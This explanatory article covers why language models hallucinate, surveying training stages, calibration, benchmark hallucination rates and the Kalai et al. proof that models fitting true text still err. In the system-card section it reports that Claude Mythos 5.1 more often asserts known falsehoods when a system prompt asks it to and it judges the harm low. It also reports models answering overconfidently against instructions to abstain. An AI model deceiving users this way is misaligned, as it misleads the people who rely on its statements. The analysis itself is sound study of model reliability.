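# Why language models hallucinate, and whether training on negative or contrastive examples reduces it

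## Hallucination, overconfidence and the stages of training

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models run chatbots like ChatGPT, and they sometimes produce fluent but false statements, such as a convincing but invented date of birth or court case. Researchers call these hallucinations and disagree about their causes. One proposed cause is that models learn mostly by imitating text and rarely see text marked as wrong. If so, training them on negative examples, meaning text marked as wrong, should reduce hallucination.

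### What counts as a hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it makes a plausible statement that is false or that its source or prompt does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

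That error is extrinsic, meaning that it concerns the world and the prompt doesn't contain the answer. An intrinsic error contradicts the prompt. When the same researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question and has one D.

Papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, so an answer that has become false because the world changed after training does not count. A test that compares answers with an up-to-date reference would mark it wrong. Alansari and Luqman's survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), classifies naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* as an intrinsic error because it contradicts the reference answer, but under the *HalluLens*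 definition it is extrinsic. In the survey, a true statement can also be an extrinsic hallucination if the source text does not contain it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures, and two rates with the same name may not be comparable.

### Wrong, overconfident, or failing to abstain

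*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions. One is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. The test grades "28.0" as incorrect and "25" as partially correct. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a source, that counts as an abstention, as does answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to give a specific answer.

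A model is overconfident when it expresses or acts on more certainty than its rate of being right justifies. Overconfidence therefore depends on the model's record as well as the answer, while error depends only on the answer. Suppose a model gets one in three questions of this kind right. "It is certainly 28.0" is then wrong and overconfident, and "Perhaps 28, but I would not rely on it" is wrong but not overconfident. "It is certainly 24.8" is correct but still overconfident, because the model gives a false figure in the same tone two times out of three.

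Failing to abstain is a separate fault, and it depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model this penalty in advance. With a confidence threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering, so it should abstain. If there were no penalty for wrong answers, the same model should answer. So "28.0, and I am about 60% sure" may be an honest report of uncertainty and still be a failure to abstain under the 90% rule.

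### Next-token prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Training adjusts the model's internal weights, written θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a text of T tokens the standard loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

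where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position t and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Minimising the sum makes the training text as probable as possible under the model, hence the name maximum likelihood.

Standard training treats every token in the training text as a positive example, something to make more probable. A forum post that names Sydney as Australia's capital gets the same treatment as an encyclopedia entry that names Canberra. *The Cringe Loss* (2023), which introduces one alternative, says that standard training "treats all training data as positive examples".

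The web contains plenty of text marked as wrong, such as lists of common myths, but the training loss does not treat that text as a negative example. Training on the sentence "it is a myth that the capital is Sydney" raises the probability of all its words in that context, including the false claim. Whether the model then keeps the claim and its label together is an empirical question, and the results in *Believe It or Not* (2025) are discouraging. The paper trained models on synthetic documents about false facts, some of which opened with a notice that the document was meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the models easily identified such documents as false. Training on them could still increase the models' measured belief in the claims, though the notices weakened the effect.

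### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents well but may respond to a question with more questions, since some documents contain lists of questions. All later training, which turns the base model into an assistant, is called post-training.

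The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter phases on selected and longer documents. For the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step, post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.3 million example answers. SFT uses the same maximum-likelihood loss as pretraining, usually summed over only the answer and not the question. For many programming problems, the team generated up to 16 solutions with another model, tested them, and kept the ones that passed. They discarded the solutions that failed, so those did not contribute to the loss.

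Rejected answers first enter at the next stage, preference training. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) widened the gap in probability between the two. This signal is contrastive because it depends on the difference between a better and a worse text. Some of the rejected answers will have been correct but worse than the preferred ones, because the team took them unfiltered from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took the preferred answers from one with 32 billion.

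The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model samples its own answers and an algorithm updates the model based on their scores. On mathematics problems, for example, a program compares the answer with the known solution, and training makes failed attempts less likely relative to successful ones. The roughly 100,000 prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. No separate domain covered recall of facts about the world, although a judge model that scores chat answers may give a false claim a low score.

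In this standard order, a model is first trained on text marked as worse during preference training, and on text marked as wrong by an explicit check only during RL. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, group both stages into a single final phase and say that negative examples first appear there. This order is customary but not required. One Olmo 3 variant goes straight from the base model to RL, and *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, ran RL before DPO.

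In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta moved the signal even earlier, into pretraining. They split pretraining documents into 128-token chunks and had a finished model judge candidate continuations: the original text, a rewritten version, and attempts by the model in training. One variant uses preference pairs, with the best-scoring candidate as the preferred text and the worst-scoring as the rejected text. Continuing the pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with such methods improved factuality by a relative 36.2% over standard pretraining. But the comparison changes several things at once, including where the good text comes from, so it does not isolate the effect of the rejected text.

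### The positive-only hypothesis

The hypothesis is that training on positive continuations alone causes hallucination, because a model that has only seen text to imitate cannot tell a true continuation from one that merely sounds true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a public summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, comes close to this when it describes pretraining as showing "only positive examples of fluent language", without true or false labels. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that negative feedback is much more powerful in formal learning theory. Alansari and Luqman's survey lists a lack of negative examples among the causes of hallucination in pretraining. Its supporting figure, that a negative example can improve accuracy up to ten times as much as a positive one, matches Hamdan and Yuret's multiple-choice result, so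 the survey adds little independent evidence.

OpenAI also says that labels would not remove all errors, since no number of labelled photographs would let a program work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

Positive examples also carry some negative pressure, because the probabilities at each position sum to one and raising one continuation must lower others. Suppose the training text follows "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50, "Sydney" 0.30, "a" (as in "a planned city") 0.15, and everything else 0.05. In the usual architecture, a training step pushes down the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability, so "Sydney" gets a push of 0.30 and "a" one of 0.15. "Sydney" gets the larger push only because it was more probable. If the two probabilities were swapped, "a" would get the larger push, even though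 it can begin a true sentence. Once "Canberra" has reached 0.60, the loss on that token is 0.51 whether most of the remaining 0.40 is on "Sydney" or none of it is.

This indirect pressure is enough for a fact that the training text repeats thousands of times, and large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. When a fact is repeated less often, the pressure can fail to make plausible falsehoods any less likely, because similar texts share the model's weights. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers from a set of preference pairs, and tracked the probability of the rejected answers, which it never trained on. Preferred and rejected answers became more probable together. Both are assistant dialogue, and the extra probability came from other kinds of text, so the total still summed to one. Rejected answers in that dataset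 are less liked and not necessarily false, but Hamdan and Yuret saw something similar with real errors. As they trained a model on correct answers to school science questions, unrelated text became less likely, while the probability of plausible wrong answers hardly changed.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when the probability it states or implies matches how often it is right. Suppose three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 60% to the other 50, 30 of which are right, so it is calibrated. Model B assigns 95% to every answer and is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Model C assigns 75% to every answer, which is also calibrated but much less useful. If all three abstain below 80% confidence, A gives 50 answers with 5 errors, B gives 100 answers with 25 errors, and C gives none.

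Base models tend to do well by this standard. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that if scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet minimized it. They reprint plots from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after RL.

A calibrated model can still produce overconfident text. A base model might give each of three birthdays a probability of one third, which could accurately reflect its evidence. It then samples one and writes "born on 3 July" as flatly as a biographer who had looked the date up. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues more generally that a model imitating better-informed people will in effect guess the information it lacks, then act as confidently as if it had observed it. The post also predicts that a model will be too cautious where it has more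 information than the people it imitates. It offers reasoning but no experiment, though the mechanism requires only faithful imitation.

### Three hallucination rates

A hallucination rate is the share of answers or claims that are wrong, but studies use different denominators. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row uses the definition from Jackson and colleagues, who divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it answered partly correctly or declined to answer.

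| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Wrong, as a share of all responses | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of those not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Wrong answers as a share of all responses show how often a user should expect a falsehood. Wrong answers as a share of responses that are not correct show what the model does when it lacks the answer, but this rate can get worse as the model learns more. Suppose a model gives 20 right answers, 40 wrong answers and 40 abstentions, and then learns 30 of the facts on which it abstained. It still gives 40 wrong answers, so the first rate stays at 40%, while the second rises from 50% (40 of 80) to 80% (40 of 50). Some studies leave out abstentions and count only attempted questions, which gives error rates of 54% and 76% for the two OpenAI models.

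Errors in long texts need a smaller unit than the whole response. Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as a single error, but remark that it would be natural to consider degrees of error for something like a biography. The usual method is to split the text into separate claims and report the share that are false. A biography with 20 claims, 4 of them false, scores 20%. Cutting it to 10 claims, 2 of them false, leaves the rate unchanged, although the reader meets half as many falsehoods. Adding 20 safe, true claims to the original lowers the rate to 10% without removing any falsehoods.

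## How often current models state falsehoods with confidence

Published hallucination rates for models released since mid-2025 range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 4.2% on one test and 51% on another.

### AA-Omniscience at its launch

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, the test that included the coal coke question. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to write questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The agent also revised ambiguous questions. For example, many cases deal with remoteness of damage in contract law, so a question that asked "which case" was changed to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team tried the questions on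 models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The test therefore measures how models perform near the limits of their knowledge and is a poor guide to how often they err on everyday requests.

Models answer from memory, without web search or documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the answers. The main score is the Omniscience Index:

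$$\mathrm{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Here c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions. A correct answer adds one point and an incorrect answer subtracts one, so a model with probability q of being right expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points from answering. Answering therefore raises its expected score only when q is above 50%. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth.

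GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 61% that it answered wrongly, was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61). Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 22% by the same calculation.

| AA-Omniscience, November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | Grok 4 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
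|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 39% | 39% | 36% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, of those not fully right) | 81% | 64% | 49% | 26% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 49% | 39% | 31% | 22% |
| Omniscience Index | −10 | about 0 | 4.8 | −6 |
| Wrong, of answers that were either right or wrong | 56% | 50% | 46% | 58% |

Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's because Haiku answered fewer questions. The last row shows that when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, so users had no more reason to believe its answers.

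GPT-5 and Haiku were also overconfident in choosing when to answer, whatever their tone. The prompt told them to prefer abstention, but each got fewer than half of its answers right. A model that answered only when it had a better than even chance of being right would get most of its answers right.

Which of the two did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Haiku leads on the index, −6 to −10, where each wrong answer loses a full point. If a wrong answer lost half a point, GPT-5 would lead by about 14 to 5. GPT-5 leads whenever the penalty is below roughly 0.83 points.

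General ability predicted these results poorly. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a composite of ten other tests but badly on the index, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, did well on the index.

### More knowledge and more attempts in 2026

Over the next ten months, the best models answered many more questions correctly, but several also became less likely to abstain. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67.2% accuracy, the highest it had measured, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%.

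That nine-point rise amounts to fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions. Wrong answers rose from 22.0% of all questions for Fable 5 to 23.8% for Fable 5.1. Right answers rose by the same 1.8 points, so the index stayed at about 43. If the two models have roughly the same factual knowledge, the additional answers were right about half the time, which is the break-even point for this index. With any heavier penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5.

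Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw the same pattern in its tests of Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without reference material, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when it was uncertain. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose by 14 points to 50%, even though its overall score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's.

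A model can become more accurate and more willing to abstain at the same time, as GPT-6 Astra did. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on 9 September, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining or answering partially, when it lacks the right one. It is unclear from this result which change in training was responsible.

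In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so results from the two can't be compared directly.

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with 79% accuracy and a net score (formerly called the index) of 67. The 12-point difference is the approximate share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Of the 21 questions in every 100 that it does not get right, it answers about 12 wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Yet only about 13% of its definite answers are wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5 (high) on a question set that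 was probably easier. Most of that improvement came from knowing more, since the hallucination rate fell much less.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. Whatever its accuracy, it answers at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, far fewer than Fable 5.2. It also answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, which has the three highest accuracies, from 77% to 79%, at different settings.

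A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B has the next-lowest rate after two Gemini models, at 8%, and its name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters. A model of that size can hold few facts of this kind, so it presumably declines to answer nearly every question. If it got 5% of the questions right, it would answer 8% of the remaining 95% wrongly, which is 7.6% of all questions. About three in five of its definite answers would then be false.

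Because of how the hallucination rate is counted, a model's score in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking can fall slightly when it replaces abstentions with correct answers. AA-Omniscience accuracy is worth up to 10 points in that ranking, and a low hallucination rate is worth up to 5. Fable 5.2 gets about 10.04 points from the two together. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of them ones on which it now abstains, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its hallucination rate to 60%, and it would get 10.00 points.

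### Conversations with web search

People rarely use current assistants the way AA-Omniscience tests them. Many chatbots can search the web, and users ask follow-up questions. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, attempted to measure hallucination under those conditions. It has 950 opening prompts about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. A separate model, playing the user, added two follow-up questions to make each conversation three turns long, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

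Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, the lowest rate of any configuration tested. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search. Both models date from late 2025, so these figures do not cover the newest models.

Search halved the rate for Opus 4.5, which suggests that missing knowledge caused many of its errors. The remaining errors are harder to explain by missing knowledge alone. A model with search can find a real court judgment and then attribute to it a ruling that it does not contain. To catch this, someone has to compare the claim with the text, because checking that the cited source exists is not enough. The questions also concentrate on niche information that is rare in training data and where a mistake could have serious consequences. As with AA-Omniscience, this makes the rates much higher than a typical user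 would see.

### Developers' own figures

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes its tests and risks. OpenAI's cards have reported errors on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, a second-hand account of one card, gives two rates for each model:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
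|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns are consistent. If each response contained seven or eight claims and errors fell on them at random, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would put at least one error in roughly 5.8% of responses. This is a rough check, because real errors probably cluster and the second column counts only major ones. A developer can therefore truthfully report an error rate below 1% even when about one response in 17 contains a major error. Progress was uneven, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 by both measures.

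OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that the figures changed within hours to 2% and 9.4%, then changed back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test set-up. Noise of that size can halve a rate of 4%. Astra's rate was about two thirds lower than Sol's in one version of the page and nearly four fifths lower in the other, so the evidence that Astra hallucinates less than Sol is stronger than the evidence for either exact rate.

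Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details" of this test and omits the number of items. From sampling alone, a rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and about 0.6 with 5,000.

Anthropic's cards separate several kinds of falsehood. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for factual errors and for errors about the model's input. The factual tests run without web search, and graders mark each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure.

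The later card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model more often follows instructions in a system prompt (the text a business gives a model before users reach it) to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. The reader still receives a confident falsehood, but more knowledge or better calibration would not prevent it.

### Stated confidence

None of these rates measures how confident a model sounded. AA-Omniscience counts a reply as an abstention only if it gives no answer, so a model that hedged every doubtful answer would get the same hallucination rate as one that gave the same answers without hedging.

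Measuring calibration directly requires models to state their confidence as a number. The standard prompt for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, requests a confidence score with each answer. Artificial Analysis uses this prompt but reports only accuracy, overall and separately for reasoning and knowledge questions, so its results don't show whether the models' stated confidence can be trusted.

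The abstention figures give partial evidence of overconfidence. They showed it in GPT-5 and Haiku because most of the answers those models gave were wrong. They can't settle whether Fable 5.2 is overconfident, because its definite answers are right 87% of the time. That average could include many answers given at 99% confidence and a smaller group of guesses with a 30% chance of being right, and only confidence scores for individual answers would separate them.

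### Why one model looks reliable on one test and poor on another

OpenAI's models have results on very different tests, and the gaps between tests are larger than the gaps between models.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI, prompts like real conversations | Incorrect claims | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI, prompts like real conversations | Responses with a major error | 5.8% |
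| GPT-5.2 Thinking | HalluHard, with web search | Cases with a hallucination | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's internal hallucination test | Little published detail | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AA-Omniscience | Wrong, of questions not fully right | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal hallucination test | Little published detail | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience | Wrong, of questions not fully right | 51% |

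The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap. Most ordinary requests concern things a large model knows well, so a test that samples them will find few errors. AA-Omniscience starts with hard questions and then excludes the ones the model got right from the denominator, which leaves the cases where an error is most likely. A model can have a high rate on this measure and still be right about nearly everything a particular user asks.

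Tests also differ on what a model should do when it is unsure. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew people, companies, paintings and other subjects at random from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They asked 25 models to write an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, for example, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. A model earns one point for each correct fact and one point if it says it does not recognise the subject.

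A model should therefore answer if its expected accuracy is above one fact in three. With a 40% chance on each fact, it should answer here, for an expected 1.2 points. It should abstain on AA-Omniscience, and it should abstain on nearly everything under the 90% rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. No fixed policy for when to answer can be best on all three, so a model that does not adjust to the scoring rule will look cautious on one test and reckless on another.

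Tests also differ in how they score omissions. Robertson and colleagues mark a requested fact as incorrect if the response leaves it out. A model that described Williams's career accurately but did not mention the children would lose a point, just as it would for inventing a daughter. A test that counts false claims as a share of all claims would not penalize the omission.

The grader is usually a language model, and it also makes mistakes. Robertson and colleagues found that their automatic check on whether a response described the right subject agreed with human judgments 79% of the time, and their check on individual facts agreed 88% of the time. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human graders better than the other models they tried. Artificial Analysis switched its grader to GPT-5.6 Luna for version 1.1, so differences between the two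 versions' results may also come from the grader rather than the models being tested.

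## Why fitting correct text still produces false statements

Some hallucinations are falsehoods that a model repeats from its training text. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model that fits its training text well can still be bound to make errors even when all of that text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

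Any proof that fitting correct text leads to false statements has to account for models that never make any. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free training set. The proof relies on the fact that both are bad at predicting new text from the same source as the training data.

### Using a language model as a classifier

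The argument starts from a set of plausible texts, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). If the texts are statements of one person's birthday, V contains the true date and E contains the 364 false ones. Training text comes from a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

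Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a simpler task, Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task through the probabilities it assigns. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test items this rule gets wrong. The classifier is only a device for the proof, so nobody has to train the model on labelled errors.

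The two rates are related by

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and A is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. So δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts in A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

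The proof treats texts above and below the cutoff separately. Each error above the cutoff adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, because the errors share half of the test equally. The model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate. Below the cutoff, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Their contribution to the misclassification rate is half the share of the training distribution that lies below the cutoff. The model gives texts below the cutoff that same share of its own probability, to within δ. Each of the |V| valid texts has probability at most 1/|E| there, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability below the cutoff belongs to errors.

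The bound gives only a minimum for how often the model makes false statements. If the model has seen the birthday, it might assign 90% probability to the true date and spread the other 10% evenly over the false ones. The classifier then makes no mistakes, but the model still states a false date one time in ten.

### Why training keeps δ small

Base models tend to be calibrated because training removes any gain from rescaling their probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to δ. Suppose texts above the cutoff make up 70% of the training distribution but 90% of what the model generates, so δ is 0.2. Multiply the model's probabilities for those texts by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities so that they again sum to one. The average loss on text from p changes by

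$$-\,p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), which is 0.2 here. Lowering s therefore reduces the loss until s is about 0.26, where the model generates these texts 70% of the time. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training should leave δ near zero.

The loss in this argument is measured on new text from the same source. The program that recites its training documents gives zero probability to any other document, so its loss on new text is infinite. Its δ is roughly the share of new text that was missing from its training set, which is large enough to make the bound uninformative.

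A small δ does not require knowledge, since the model that spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates had a δ of zero. δ also differs from ordinary calibration. A chatbot could state its confidence accurately and abstain whenever that confidence was low, yet have a large δ because abstentions are rare in its training text.

The loss also explains why a base model doesn't learn to abstain on its own. Suppose the training text gives birthdays for people the model knows nothing about, as obituaries do. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, whichever date appears. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the other 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of about 10.5. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the first model, even though that model will state a false date 364 times out of 365.

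*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that always gives the same hedged answer naming Paris is nearly always correct, but its loss is high whenever the training text differs from that answer. A model can get a lower loss by spreading probability over many phrasings and places, including wrong places, because it then gives some probability to whatever text appears. The varied phrasings are harmless, but the model produces a false statement whenever it samples a wrong place.

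Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the pressure to produce false statements. If 20% of the responses to birthday questions are "I don't know", a calibrated model will abstain on 20% of such questions and give a date for the other 80%.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The bound matters most where valid texts are hard to tell from errors. Kalai and colleagues study an extreme case they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so learning one person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's.

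If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the trained model does not depend on it, so we can treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. The classifier's expected misclassification rate for that person is then exactly one half, the same as tossing a coin, however it has labeled the 365 dates.

This also limits what negative examples can do. A text that marks 3 July as the wrong birthday for someone rules out one date in 365, and a hundred such texts, each with a different date, would still leave 265 possibilities. Wrong birthdays for other people don't narrow down that person's birthday at all. Negative examples might still teach a model to abstain when it has no record of a person, but that would change when it answers without adding to its knowledge.

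To turn this into an error rate, we need to know how often a question concerns a fact missing from training. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The probability that the next observation will be something new, which statisticians call the missing mass, is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. This is because an observation removed at random from the sample would be new to the rest only if it had occurred once.

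Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training samples, N. Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

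Suppose 20 million people's birthdays each appear exactly once in 100 million training samples. The singleton rate is then 0.2. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third term is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or 0.0146. The lower bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ.

The third term allows for luck in the sample, and it makes the bound useless for small datasets:

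| Training samples | Allowance for luck | Lower bound, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.90 | below 0 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 0.193 |

The theorem also contains an upper bound. A simple algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data, abstains on the remaining questions as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. It has a δ of zero, and with 100 million samples its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the best possible calibrated model has an error rate on birthdays between 18% and just over 20%.

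That algorithm memorized the 20 million birthdays that appeared once, so it makes no errors about those people. All its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. The singletons only indicate how often these unseen people will come up. A real model may also fail to memorize a date that it saw once, which would add further errors.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier result for a simpler case, without prompts or abstentions. Its example is a post saying that someone had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because that word is likely to come next, whether or not the sentence is true. If a model uses the same probabilities to write whole posts, nearly all the lunches it describes will be invented. If half of such posts occur only once in the training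 data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the ones it generates.

More data may not reduce the singleton rate much. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few items are very common and most are rare, the share appearing exactly once often stays constant as a dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training data, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

### Errors that the singleton rate doesn't explain

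Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong. Capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the theorem predicts no errors. Models often invent references to books and articles, however, even though most publications also appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical need for these errors. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues say that the errors do not contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training text would. That explanation is plausible, but the proof does not establish it. The singleton rate is probably not the main cause of invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations.

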